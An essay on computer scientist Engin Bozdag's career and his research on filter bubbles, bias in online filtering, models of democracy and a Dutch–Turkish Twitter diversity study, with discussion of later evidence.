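# Engin Bozdag: from research on filter bubbles to privacy engineering

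## Bozdag's career and the Delft approach to ethics in design

Engin Bozdag (Bozdağ in Turkish spelling) is a computer scientist who works on privacy at Uber. In 2015 he received a doctorate in the ethics of technology from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. His thesis was about the filter bubble, the idea that websites that personalize information may leave people reading only what they already agree with. Since then he has worked mostly in industry, on how companies can build products that handle personal data properly.

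His academic articles examine how bias gets into online filtering and how to measure the range of opinion that users meet. His later talks describe how privacy specialists inside a large company review new products. USENIX, a computing association at whose conference he spoke in 2024, credits him with "one of the first works on algorithmic bias". Taken broadly, that is too generous, because Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described bias in computer systems in 1996. Bozdağ (2015) cites them in his thesis, *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, and makes the narrower claim that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet gathered in one place the factors that produce bias in online services, including personalization. Personalization here means choosing or ranking information for each user based on data about that user's behaviour, stated preferences and contacts.

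### From web engineering to privacy

Bozdag earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Delft in 2006 and a master's in 2008. His first publications, written with Ali Mesbah and Arie van Deursen between 2007 and 2009, were about AJAX, a technique that lets a web page fetch new data without reloading. They did not deal with ethics. Among other things, they compared having the server send data to the browser whenever the data changes with having the browser check repeatedly for changes.

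From September 2008 to November 2010, Bozdag worked in industry, including at Google and the Dutch insurer ASR. His author page at Internet Policy Review, which dates from his doctoral years, lists his Google job as search quality associate. This work may help explain why he later emphasized the role of the people who run a search engine, as well as its algorithms, in his account of bias.

Bozdag began his doctorate in November 2010, after winning a Mozaiek grant from NWO, the Dutch research council. He remained a doctoral candidate until November 2014, and in that last year spent two months in Berlin as a fellow of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society. He defended his thesis on 16 September 2015, by which time he already had a job at the Software Improvement Group (SIG). His promotors, the professors formally responsible for a Dutch doctorate, were Jeroen van den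 Hoven and Ibo van de Poel, both ethicists of technology. Martijn Warnier was co-promotor, a supporting supervisor.

The order of his next jobs is less clear. The Org's *Engin Bozdag*, an undated profile on a site that collects company organisation charts, lists a consulting position at PwC Nederland, the Dutch arm of the accounting and consulting firm, but gives no years for it. The evidence for his work at Philips, the health technology company, is firmer. According to USENIX's *Engin Bozdag, Uber*, a 2020 conference biography, he led the technical side of Philips's programme to implement the GDPR, the European Union's main law on personal data.

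By 2020 he had moved to Uber as a senior privacy architect. He was in charge of the technical privacy review, in which privacy specialists assess how a planned product or feature handles personal data. The announcement of an undated Privado webinar, *Adapting Privacy & Security for GenAI*, lists him as senior staff privacy architect, a title he probably held next. By 2024 he was principal privacy architect and led Uber's privacy architecture team.

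Bozdag still seems to be Uber's principal privacy architect. His member page at 4TU.Ethics, the ethics centre shared by four Dutch technical universities, listed him in that post in July 2026. According to the page, he leads privacy by design at Uber, the principle that privacy protections belong in a system from the start of its development, and represents the Netherlands on an international standards committee for it. The page is undated, however. The biography on his author page at Manning, his book publisher, is also undated and identifies his employer only as "a global tech company", where he leads AI security and privacy design.

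Bozdag has kept some ties with universities. He has given guest lectures at Delft and at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, and his entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes a 2019 chapter he wrote with five others on mobile phone use in Turkish provinces that host refugees. His doctorate is described as "algorithmic bias and technology ethics" in the 2020 biography and as "AI Ethics" in the 2024 one. Much of the thesis is political philosophy and media theory, which may surprise readers who know it by the later label.

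Bozdag is currently writing a book, *AI Governance*, with Stefano Bennati, who leads responsible AI and privacy engineering at a data company. The publisher, Manning, began releasing chapters in November 2025. A 4TU.Ethics notice of 20 August 2026 gave fall 2026 for the finished ebook, and a bookseller lists the paperback for 30 March 2027. In their welcome letter to readers, the two complain that existing guidance on generative AI was scattered, too high-level, or confined to security, privacy or ethics alone, when in practice the three overlap. They organise the book around a cycle in which a company sets out its intent and the risks, reviews the implementation, checks again before launch, monitors the live system and learns from what goes wrong. They also separate companies by how they get their AI, since a firm that uses a finished web application controls far less than one that hosts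 its own model, and so is responsible for different safeguards.

### The filter bubble

Bozdag was only a few months into his doctorate when the American activist Eli Pariser published *The Filter Bubble: What the Internet Is Hiding from You* in 2011. The subject took its name from the book, which was also the starting point for Bozdag's thesis.

To explain Pariser's theory, Bozdag gives a hypothetical example in which two people search for "climate change" on the same search engine. The engine ranks pages for each of them using their past clicks, stated likes and online contacts. One gets sites arguing that climate change is not real, and the other gets sites arguing that it is. Neither asked for this ranking or sees the other's results. Bozdag also describes how an outsider could test for such differences, using a tool that repeats a user's query under a set of artificial profiles and shows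 which results only one of them received. Platforms were blocking such tools at the time, often as unauthorized access, and he wanted platforms to add them to a list of permitted visitors.

Pariser blamed commercial incentives, arguing that online services favour accuracy over variety and chance discovery, often because accurate results keep users coming back. Even a user who deliberately befriends people with opposing politics may never see their posts, because the platform quietly removes those it predicts the user will dislike. Pariser wrote of "invisible autopropaganda, indoctrinating us with our own ideas", and wanted platforms to show people important and uncomfortable things as well as easy ones.

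Bozdag separates two complaints that are often conflated in this debate. The first is that filters reduce users' autonomy. Users who do not know that a filter exists cannot object to it, and those who do know still have trouble working out what is missing, since everybody's results differ and an unfiltered version is often unavailable. The second is that filters reduce diversity, because fewer sources, topics and opinions reach the user. Addressing the first complaint would not necessarily address the second, since users with full control over their filters might shut out everyone they disagree with.

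To explain why either should matter morally, Bozdag's thesis relies partly on work by van den Hoven, who argued with Emma Rooksby in 2008 that information is a "primary good". This is the political philosopher John Rawls's term for things that are useful to anyone, whatever they want from life. People need information to plan their lives rationally and take part in society, so liberty is worth less to those who cannot get it. In the early years of the internet, the obstacle was mostly a lack of hardware. Bozdag argues that access now depends on whether people can find the right information or stumble upon it.

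Pariser had critics from the start. Google replied that it limits personalization and promotes variety on certain topics. The writer David Weinberger thought the internet was too young and the research too hard to interpret to draw firm conclusions. He added that newspapers and offline life are fragmented too, and that democracy needs some bubbles because people who broadly agree have to find each other before they can build a political movement. Kieron O'Hara and a colleague judged the evidence too weak to justify regulation.

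Bozdag responded by questioning what researchers were measuring. In HIIG's *Information bubbles, are they a myth* (2014), a blog post from his Berlin fellowship, he discusses a Facebook study of 250 million users. Facebook's researchers had removed certain incoming items from some users' feeds, and they concluded that distant acquaintances bring people novel information and so burst the bubble. He objects that a website can be new to users without containing any view that challenges them. The study may well be right about novelty, but it doesn't resolve the political concern.

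Bozdag defines the filter bubble more broadly than Pariser does. By 2015 other researchers were applying the term to things users do to themselves, and he followed them. His definition covers biases in the design and daily operation of platforms, as well as selective exposure, the psychologists' term for people's habit of seeking out information that suits them. It also includes the "echo chambers" described by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which like-minded people talk among themselves and drift towards more extreme positions.

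This matches how people had come to use the word, but it means the same finding can count for or against the filter bubble, depending on the definition. A study might find that users meet few opposing views mainly because of whom they befriend and what they click. That would be a filter bubble on Bozdag's definition but evidence against one on Pariser's, because the algorithm contributes little. Anyone comparing studies has to check which definition each one uses, and a remedy aimed only at the ranking algorithm would leave much of the wider problem unsolved.

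### Value sensitive design and its critics

The method of the thesis is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop in the 1990s. It builds human values into technology from the beginning of the design process, and it defines a value loosely, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The work consists of three kinds of investigation, which designers are supposed to repeat as they learn more:

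- Conceptual investigations identify the values that a technology touches and work out what each one means, with help from fields such as philosophy or media studies. For the filter bubble, this is where someone has to decide whether "diversity" means novelty, a balance between two big parties, or a hearing for small groups.
- Empirical investigations look at people, through interviews, surveys, observation or measurements of what users do.
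- Technical investigations examine how the properties of a system support or hinder the values, and translate those values into features of a design.

Bozdag thought the filter bubble needed all three because skipping the first had damaged the other two. Empirical studies reached conflicting results partly because each relied on one unstated interpretation of the problem. Designers had built tools that did very different things, though they presented all of them as ways to fight filter bubbles.

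He also reports criticisms of the method. Many critics reject its founders' view that certain values are universal, even if they play out differently across cultures. Several object to starting from the founders' list of values because it comes from Western, upper-class academics, and Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues warned in 2009 that a researcher who starts with any list may miss values outside it. In 2012, Alan Borning and Michael Muller drew attention to the researcher's own culture, assumptions and relationship to the people under study. Others think the method gives the people affected too little opportunity to deliberate together.

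The most serious objection, to my reader's eye or any philosopher's, is that value sensitive design comes with no ethical theory.

It does not settle which values count or what to do when two of them, such as privacy and security, conflict. A designer who surveys users and builds in whatever they report treats their preferences as moral reasons. Critics call this a naturalistic fallacy because it infers what is right from what people happen to want.

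In a 2011 workshop paper, Bozdag and Job Timmermans identified the values at stake in personalization by reviewing publications, news and opinion pieces about it, rather than starting from a ready-made list. The values they found were viewpoint diversity, freedom from bias, privacy, informed consent, autonomy, transparency and identity. The thesis focuses on the first two and also discusses transparency.

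This answers the complaint about lists fairly well, since the values come from an actual dispute about the technology. It does less to answer the other complaints. The researcher still has to decide which articles to read and which values to take from them, so the researcher's own outlook still affects the result. People who write opinion pieces about Google are also hardly representative of its users. And a public debate is empirical evidence of what people worry about, which doesn't establish whether they are right to worry. Bozdag turns to political philosophy for help with that question, but he finds several theories of democracy there and does not choose between them. He ends by advising designers to discuss their goals and norms openly with the public.

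### The question and plan of the thesis

The main question is "How can we design for viewpoint diversity, so that filter bubbles are avoided?" Bozdag splits it into four smaller questions and gives each a chapter. The chapter on what a filter bubble is and what causes it had appeared as a journal article in 2013. To examine whether viewpoint diversity can be defined precisely enough to measure, he draws on *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (2014), a study of Dutch and Turkish Twitter users with Qi Gao, Geert-Jan Houben and Warnier. He also examines which problems filter bubbles pose for different models of democracy and what design can do about them. He and van den Hoven published an article on this in 2015.

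In the technical part of his thesis, Bozdag studies software that other people had made rather than building his own, and asks which idea of democracy each tool serves. Designers can therefore learn more from the thesis about their own assumptions than about what to build.

The fourth question concerns the ethics of the remedies. Platforms test changes to their filters by experimenting on users, and most tools meant to counter filter bubbles are experiments themselves. Bozdag's example is Facebook's emotional contagion study, which he first wrote about with Cornelius Puschmann in 2014. To find out whether moods spread from person to person, Facebook had randomly left posts with positive or negative words out of the feeds of hundreds of thousands of people. Many scholars and journalists were outraged when the results came out that year.

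Bozdag and Puschmann collected the arguments of the experiment's defenders and critics and examined where the two sides failed to address each other's points, without trying to rule on the experiment themselves. The sides disagreed about how risky such tests are, what informed consent requires, and whether the tests are more acceptable because platforms run them all the time, perhaps unavoidably. Bozdag and Puschmann trace much of this disagreement to an unequal relationship in which data scientists can see and change what users read but users cannot see what the data scientists are doing. They accept that a company may well have its users' interests in mind, but say users need to be able to judge that for themselves.

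## How bias enters online filtering, and why democracies might care

Bozdag was already writing in 2011 about users who cannot see what a platform does with their information. In *Values in the filter bubble*, Bozdag and Timmermans use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of filtering, in which a sender offers messages, a gatekeeper decides which ones to pass on, and a receiver chooses which to read and which to believe. A newspaper reader who skips an article at least knows it was there, but personalization happens earlier, at the gatekeeper stage, so users never learn about the messages it removes.

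They don't want platforms to stop filtering. They accept what the legal scholar Yochai Benkler calls the Babel objection, which is that people with far too much information need some way of sorting it. Letting users turn filtering off would be a poor remedy, since those who did would again have more information than they could sort.

They discuss three values in detail, beginning with autonomy. Nobody can sift through all the available information alone, so people should be able to inspect and influence whatever filters it for them.

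Two searches illustrate the second value, transparency. A user in the Netherlands who types "Ajax", meaning the Greek hero, gets a page of results about the Amsterdam football club. The mistake is obvious, and the user can reword the query. But if the same user searches for "best digital camera" and Google has inferred from earlier searches that price matters most, the results look sensible and the user cannot tell that they are slanted. Bozdag and Timmermans would rather have the service tell users when it is personalizing and on what basis. They doubt that it would help much for search engines to disclose their rules in full, as Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum had demanded, because spammers would exploit the rules, companies would want to protect trade secrets, and ordinary users would not understand the rules.

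The third value, identity, comes from Nissenbaum's work on privacy. She argued that people's expectations about sharing information vary by setting, such as among friends or at work. Bozdag and Timmermans apply this to the information people receive. In their example, a Facebook user ignores a contact's photos but would like to see that person's work-related links. Facebook's software wrongly infers that the user has no interest in the contact at all.

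They end with three guidelines for designers: let users have different identities in different contexts, let them customize the filter and correct the identity it has built for them, and show them that identity and the criteria the filter uses. They call the list tentative and base their analysis only on their own use of these services and on Pariser's book.

### The 2013 model of gatekeeping

Two years later, Bozdag turned from values to the mechanisms that produce bias. Editors once did most of the gatekeeping, the selection of which information reaches an audience, and media researchers had long studied how bias arises in newsrooms. Several of them nevertheless treated online platforms as neutral. Axel Bruns, for example, had described Twitter as a neutral space for covering the news collaboratively. In *Bias in algorithmic filtering and personalization*, Bozdag (2013) looked for counterparts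 to the newsroom model on platforms. Most of his examples date from 2004 to 2012, and the services have changed a good deal since.

To illustrate the model, suppose a small Dutch newspaper reports that a factory is polluting a canal.

A search engine first has to collect the report. If the newspaper's website blocks the software that search engines use to read the web, the report never enters the index, so no later stage can include it. This is coverage bias. Bozdag's example is Google, which has admitted that it does not index all of the trillion pages on the web, partly because it decides, before anyone types a query, that some of them are not useful to searchers.

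If the report gets into the index, an algorithm ranks it against everything else, using factors and weights chosen by its designers. Giving weight to popularity hurts small newspapers, and outsiders can manipulate a ranking once they know roughly how it works. A company may also favour its own services. Bozdag shows how novelty can affect ranking with the example of Twitter's list of trending topics, which favoured new and fast-growing topics over those that were only large. The hashtag #OccupyWallStreet, used by protesters against economic inequality, trended around the world. It didn't trend in the United States, though #IcantRespectYouIf did, because it had trended there before and few new people were taking it up. A pollution story that builds slowly over months would do badly under the same rule.

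Staff can then overrule the algorithm. Google once removed the entire website of the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* from its index for violating company policy, and it has admitted to keeping whitelists that exempt some sites from its algorithms. Staff also handle removal requests from governments and copyright holders, so the factory's owner might get the report removed by claiming copyright in one of its photographs. Written rules don't fully solve this, because reviewers apply them differently. Facebook restored some pages it had deleted as offensive, and in some cases blamed the individual reviewer.

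Next comes personalization, where Bozdag examines several inputs:

- **Preferences and past behaviour.** Readers who have told a service that they dislike politics may not get the report, but people are poor judges of their own interests. In a study Bozdag cites, some people who claimed to have no interest in politics were thinking only of local politics, and later showed interest in international affairs.
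- **Location.** A service that favours local content may hide the report from people elsewhere, even if they know a lot about water pollution.
- **Other users' votes.** On Reddit, a site where users vote on links, the first ten votes counted as much as the next hundred. A report posted while most users were asleep could sink before many people had judged it.
- **Contacts.** Spotify, the music service, showed users what their Facebook friends had listened to, and ignored the groups into which users had sorted those friends. Bozdag objects that people trust different friends on different subjects, and a filter of this kind cannot tell whose judgement to trust on a polluted canal.
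- **Advertisers.** Newspapers have dropped stories under pressure from advertisers, and Bozdag argues that platforms face the same pressure. His evidence is thin here. He shows that platforms live off advertising and sell highly targeted ads, but gives no case of an advertiser persuading one to bury a story.

Even after all this, the report has to appear where people will look. Joachims and Radlinski found that users looked at any given result below third place in fewer than half of their searches.

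Bozdag mainly argues that replacing editors with algorithms does not remove human bias. People decide what the algorithm takes into account, and other people intervene once it is running. He also disagrees with the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who expected personalization to reduce the bias towards popular websites by giving each user a different ranking. Bozdag accepts that popularity may count for less, but argues that personalization introduces new biases and leaves some old ones in place.

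The 2013 paper also complicates the advice from 2011, because giving people full control of the filter will not necessarily make them more autonomous if they misjudge their own interests. Bozdag suggests that a search engine could make its own guesses, explain them and ask users simple questions to check them.

### What the model adds to earlier work on bias

In 1996, Friedman and Nissenbaum called a computer system biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three types of bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who build the system, and usually exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, as when a small screen leaves some options out of view. Emergent bias appears once people are using the system, for example when its designers provided written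 instructions but its users turn out to be unable to read.

Bozdag cites all three types but organises his own account by stage, so an investigator can see where in a working service to look. He also pays much more attention to staff who intervene after launch. For example, Facebook removed a photo of two men kissing from a user's page for breaking its terms of service. If the reviewer was prejudiced, the prejudice existed before Facebook, but it affected the user only because someone was operating the system day to day. The 1996 types can describe this case, though rather awkwardly. Bozdag sorts such cases using categories from media research: individual judgement, company policy, and outside pressure from governments or advertisers.

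He is less strict than Friedman and Nissenbaum about what counts as bias, however. They require unfairness, whereas some items on his list, such as ranking newer posts above older ones, are not obviously unfair to anyone. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives an example. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order is a fair way to arrange queues at a conference, but here one ethnic group lost part of its schooling because of it. Similarly, Twitter's novelty rule may matter a great deal if it buries posts about a protest, though hardly at all if it buries a joke. Bozdag's stages can be used to locate the rule, but not to distinguish these two cases.

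Stinson also finds Friedman and Nissenbaum's types too coarse. The app Street Bump used drivers' smartphones to detect potholes so that a city could decide where to repair roads. It favoured richer neighbourhoods, where more people had smartphones. This bias fits the pre-existing, technical and emergent types about equally well. Stinson proposes asking separately where in a system a bias sits and who is responsible for it. Bozdag's model is good for locating bias but covers responsibility much less.

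Bozdag's emphasis on people may understate what algorithms do by themselves. *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021) argues that collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users have liked, is itself a source of bias. It favours popular items and learns from users' responses to its own earlier recommendations. This bias would remain even with good intentions and clean data. It most harms the recommendations given to people with unusual profiles, who tend to belong to already marginalized groups.

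A model like Bozdag's can show that a bias is possible, and the *Trouw* case shows that at least one of them has occurred. That is enough to support his main claim, because a single manual deletion refutes the idea that the process is wholly automatic. But it does not show that platforms are as biased as newspapers, or which stage does the most harm, since the model gives no weights to its stages and some of the biases may partly cancel out. Some examples also come from interested parties. The complaint about Google promoting its own services, for instance, came from a shopping search site that competed with them. Bozdag was aware of this gap in the evidence, and he ended by asking how much information users miss because of filters and whether they know the filters exist.

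### What four models of democracy would ask for

In *Breaking the filter bubble*, Bozdag and van den Hoven (2016) argue that why a filter bubble would be bad for a democracy depends on what one thinks democracy is for, and they compare four views. (The article appeared in 2015, although Delft's record gives 2016.)

Liberals value freedom of choice and limits on power. They object that a hidden filter removes options without the user's knowledge, and that the company supplying the information must also please advertisers. They would want designers to reveal the filter and give users control over it, but not necessarily to show users more diverse opinions. John Stuart Mill thought diversity of opinion important, but on this account most liberal thinkers require only that citizens be able to inform themselves, so someone who knowingly reads only one side is exercising a choice.

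Deliberative democrats would be less happy with that reader. They think political decisions gain legitimacy when free and equal citizens reason about them together. People who meet only opinions they agree with cannot refine their arguments, and may not even discover that others disagree. Designers who took this view would show users opposing arguments and encourage them to weigh both sides. In the thesis version of the article, Bozdağ also sets out well-known objections to the deliberative ideal, including that most citizens lack the time to master the issues and that discussion favours confident speakers.

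The republican or contestatory view comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who understands freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. Citizens do not have to agree with each decision, but they must be able to challenge it effectively. In the canal example, residents might need to know that the council had quietly changed the factory's permit. A bubble could keep this news from them and keep their protest from reaching anyone outside their circle. A contestatory platform would alert people to important political events that affect them, even when its algorithm would normally leave them out, and would help people's objections reach a large public.

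Agonists such as Chantal Mouffe regard conflict as a permanent part of politics. They want opponents to treat each other as legitimate adversaries, and suspect that a consensus will mostly reflect the views of the dominant group. Iris Marion Young similarly argued that appeals to the common good can push minorities' concerns aside. Filters make this worse if they show people only what they already like. Minorities then have to buy advertisements or game the algorithm to reach a wide audience, and few have the money or skill. Agonists would therefore ask platforms to give minority voices extra exposure, and to make clear that any selection of views is one of many possible selections.

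### The tools, and the ones that were missing

Between January and June 2014, Bozdag and van den Hoven collected 15 tools and experiments intended to counter filter bubbles. Some served liberal aims. Balancer showed people how far their reading leaned left or right, though very few changed their habits. Bobble compared a user's Google results with those returned to more than 40 other computers around the world. Another tool displayed users' bubbles on a social network and let them add or remove friends and topics, or stay in their bubble if they wanted to.

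The rest served deliberative aims. In 2010, ConsiderIt let voters in Washington State list arguments for and against ballot measures. It drew 8,823 visitors, and 468 of them submitted a position. Reflect asked readers of online comments to restate the commenter's point before arguing with it, and in a trial on the discussion site Slashdot, 247 people wrote 734 restatements. Researchers working with Microsoft's search engine Bing mixed left-wing and right-wing sources in the results for political searches, but this did not lead people to click more on the other side's outlets. When the researchers instead chose pages whose language resembled the user's own, they measured a 25% shift towards the centre.

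A tool that serves one aim can conflict with another aim. Some tools in the collection changed people's results without telling them. This may improve public debate, but liberals object to filters that do it.

None of the 15 tools met the contestatory or agonistic requirements. Minority views could appear in a tool like ConsiderIt, but Bozdağ and van den Hoven thought they would probably get lost among the popular ones. Their search method may partly explain why they found none. They looked at papers citing a 2010 experiment on presenting diverse political opinions, followed researchers in human-computer interaction on Twitter, and searched Google for terms such as "filter bubble" and "selective exposure". People who build software to expose abuses of power have little reason to use those terms.

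The two authors discuss one such project. Mülksüzleştirme, Turkish for "dispossession", is an interactive map of the links between the Turkish government, property developers and media owners. It shows, for instance, that a company involved in many government projects also owned the Turkish version of CNN. So the gap they found was among tools presented as remedies for filter bubbles, not necessarily in software as a whole. They say they do not know why designers overlooked these two views of democracy, and suggest interviewing the designers to find out.

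Bozdag and van den Hoven advise platforms to experiment with all four models, including by giving marginalized groups special attention and putting important political news in people's feeds. Facebook had already resisted this idea. A director responsible for its News Feed called promoting particular pieces of information "a very, very slippery slope". The two reply that the platforms are important news sources, whatever the companies call them, because so many people now get political news there.

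This is a good reason to care about what platforms show, but it doesn't settle who should decide. Somebody at the company would have to judge which groups are marginalized and which news is important. In 2013 Bozdag identified this kind of editorial judgement as one of the ways bias enters filtering. Discussing the goals in public, as he advises, would make such judgements easier to challenge, but somebody would still have to make them, and they could still be biased.

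### How later scholars have used and disputed the idea

The 2015 article has had many readers. Scopus, a citation database, had counted 229 citations of it by March 2026.

Other researchers have since tried to turn democratic theory into measurements. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) also start from four models of democracy, taken from their co-author Natali Helberger. The liberal and deliberative models match Bozdag and van den Hoven's, and a "critical" model resembles agonism in its concern for marginalized voices. A participatory model, in which users may read different articles but should see the same topics, replaces the contestatory one. From the four models they derive five metrics for news recommenders, including one called Alternative Voices, and they leave each media company to choose its own model. They describe the metrics as an initial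 outline whose validity still needs work, but a designer who wanted to serve one of the neglected aims could start with them.

Bruns, whom Bozdag had criticised for calling Twitter neutral, later argued in *Filter bubble* (2019) that the evidence for filter bubbles is scant and that the idea's persistence has only distracted scholars from more important questions. If he is right, the 2015 article loses much of its urgency, since all four complaints assume that filter bubbles exist. The 2013 model would be largely unaffected, because it also covers cases such as Google's removal of *Trouw* from its index, which made the newspaper disappear from all users' search results, whatever their opinions.

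## What his Twitter study measured, and later evidence on filter bubbles

Bozdag had looked for evidence himself, years before Bruns called it scant. Starting in January 2013, he and his colleagues collected tweets from the Netherlands and Turkey for a little over a month. They wanted to know whether a country's political divisions also show up in what its Twitter users read and share.

They chose the Netherlands and Turkey for their differences. Until the 1960s, Dutch society consisted of separate religious and ideological "pillars", which influenced people's choice of school, newspaper and party. The pillars had since lost much of their importance. The Dutch parliament had 12 parties, none of which could expect to govern alone, and an independent institution monitored diversity in the media. In Turkey, one party held 59% of the seats, many scholars described society as deeply polarized,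 and the broadcasting regulator acted more like a censor. If Twitter mirrored society, Dutch users should have had more varied feeds than Turkish users.

The team started with "seed users", influential news outlets, journalists, bloggers and politicians taken from sites that rank Twitter accounts. Using public sources, they sorted these accounts by political leaning into five groups in the Netherlands and nine in Turkey. They then added ordinary users who followed seed users and had retweeted at least five of their posts. After they removed spammers, 1,981 Dutch and 1,746 Turkish users remained. All of these users shared news, so the results may not apply to people who only glance at it.

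### How the measures work

Source diversity is high when the tweets a user receives from seed users are spread evenly over the political groups. The direct version counts only tweets from accounts the user follows, and the indirect version adds seed users' tweets that reach the user through other people's retweets. Output diversity applies the same calculation to what the user retweets or replies to.

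The formula comes from research on traditional media and is based on Claude Shannon's measure of entropy:

diversity = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of tweets that come from political group i, and n is the number of groups. The result is 0 if every tweet comes from one group and 1 if all groups contribute equally.

In an invented example, a user in a country with four political groups receives 20 tweets: ten from group A, five from B, five from C and none from D. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. With logarithms to base 2, the top of the fraction is (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5, since an absent group adds nothing. The bottom is log 4 = 2, so the source diversity is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. If the user retweets four of these tweets, all from group A, the output diversity is 0.

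Despite its name, input-output correlation is a yes-or-no test of whether the group that supplies most of a user's incoming tweets is also the group that the user retweets most. For the invented user, the answer is yes.

Minority access consists of two ratios. Minority reach is the share of minority accounts' tweets that reach the user. Minority exposure is the share of the user's incoming seed tweets that come from minority accounts. Suppose group C contains a large party and a small one, and the small party published 50 tweets, of which the invented user received one. Minority reach is then 2% and minority exposure is 5%. Source diversity is still 0.75, because the large party supplied the other four tweets from group C.

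So a feed can score well on diversity while including almost nothing from a minority. This can also happen when the minority has its own political group, because the formula gives the same result whichever group is missing. A Turkish user who received equal numbers of tweets from six of the nine groups, and none from the other three, would score about 0.82.

Bozdag took the idea behind minority access from the media scholars Denis McQuail and Jan van Cuilenburg, who proposed two norms in 1983. They called for media to represent opinions roughly in proportion to their support (reflection) and to give all people and ideas equal access (openness). Since most people's preferences lie near the mainstream, media that achieve reflection will usually fail at openness. As far as Bozdag and his co-authors knew, nobody had applied a measure of openness to social media before.

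### What the study found

| Measure | Netherlands | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Source diversity, direct | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Source diversity, including retweets | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Output diversity, retweets | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Output diversity, replies | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Users who mostly retweet the group they mostly receive | 33% | 47% |
| Minority reach, average user | 15% | 2% |
| Minority exposure, average user | 23% | 2% |
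| Users with minority reach below 5% | 14% | 57% |
| Users with minority exposure below 5% | 23% | 55% |

Source diversity hardly differed between the two countries and showed little sign of a bubble. Retweets by other people increased it only slightly, although an earlier study by Jisun An and colleagues had found a dramatic effect. Users were much narrower in what they shared. About a quarter in each country had a reply diversity below 0.01, so practically all their replies went to one political group. The seed users were more divided in Turkey, where 93% of the left's retweets and replies stayed on the left and 94% of the right's stayed on the right, compared with 73% and 72% in the Netherlands.

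The largest difference is in minority access. Minority accounts produced about 15% of the seed users' tweets in both countries, so minority exposure would also have been about 15% if users had received tweets in proportion to what the accounts published. Dutch users received more than that and Turkish users far less. Minority reach is harder to interpret, because the study gives no equivalent figure for the large parties, and anyone who follows a few of several hundred accounts will miss most of what the rest post.

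Some of the gap may come from who counted as a minority. Bozdag included parties with few or no seats, as well as ethnic-minority members of parliament from large parties. The Dutch list therefore has the Greens and several politicians from large parties, while the Turkish list has the Kurdish party BDP and several small newspapers and news sites. A politician from a large party probably finds an audience more easily than a small newspaper does.

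Bozdag lists other limitations. Twitter users are not representative of a country, and seed users sometimes tweet about personal matters. A retweet or reply may express disagreement, or be trolling, and he knew of no software that could analyse the meaning of Turkish tweets. People who share the same views they receive may have chosen their sources because they already held those views, and he could not tell from the data why anyone follows only one side.

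At the time, Twitter also did not personalize the timeline. Posts were missing from a user's feed because of whom that user followed and whom those people retweeted. The Turkish result is thus evidence of a filter bubble in Bozdag's wide sense, but not evidence that algorithms create one. He suggested repeating the measurements on Facebook, where an algorithm did select posts.

### Facebook's study of its own feed

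Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Bozdağ cites research by Michael Conover and colleagues, who found that American Twitter users were highly polarized in whom they retweeted but not in whom they mentioned. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 129 studies in *A systematic review of echo chamber research* to find out why researchers still disagree. They also point to differences in measurement, as well as in region, political culture and platform.

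Facebook's 2015 study, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, shows how much findings depend on the measure. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic used data on 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They scored 226,000 news stories shared between July 2014 and January 2015 by averaging the politics of the people who shared each one. They called a story "cross-cutting" if it was popular mainly with the side opposed to the user's own.

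They then followed the stories through three stages: what friends shared, what appeared in the News Feed and what users clicked on. Friends made the largest difference. If liberals had received stories from random users, about 45% would have been cross-cutting, but only 24% of the stories their friends shared were. For conservatives the figures were 40% and 35%. The News Feed's ranking reduced exposure to cross-cutting stories a little further. Liberals were 8% less likely to see a cross-cutting story than one that matched their views, and conservatives 5% less likely. Liberals were also 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story they had seen, and conservatives 17% less likely.

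Bakshy, Adamic and Messing concluded that people's own choices limit what they see more than algorithms do. This fits conservatives well, but for liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The two effects are also hard to separate because ranking depends partly on users' earlier clicks. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), the three researchers' summary for the company, reports that only 9% of American users stated their politics. These people may be unusual. Citing other critics, Bozdağ adds that the study covered a short period and that outsiders could not reproduce it.

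Bozdag himself objects to the Facebook study's idea of diversity. Facebook measured whether liberals and conservatives hear from each other, which is what a deliberative democrat would want to know. It placed every story on a single scale from liberal to conservative, so a story shared equally by both extremes scores the same as one shared only by moderates, and a small party's views have no place of their own. The Turkish minorities in his Twitter study could have disappeared from such a data set without affecting the result. However, Facebook could separate the effect of ranking from the effect of friends, which Bozdag could not do with his data. Its study is therefore better evidence about Pariser's filter bubble than the Twitter study, which is more useful for learning who gets heard.

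### Feeds since then

In the title of his article, Bozdag asks whether offline segregation affects the filter bubble. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) compares the two kinds of segregation directly and on a much larger scale, linking American voter files covering 180 million people to Twitter accounts. Users tended to form politically similar networks, but these were considerably more mixed than the places where they lived, except among older Republicans. This counts against the idea that going online cuts people off from supporters of the other party, though it doesn't show that Twitter networks are diverse in absolute terms.

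Other researchers have changed people's feeds to see whether their opinions change. The best-known attempts took place around the 2020 US election. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), one team reduced how much users saw from politically like-minded sources, and another removed reshared posts. Neither found that polarized attitudes declined.

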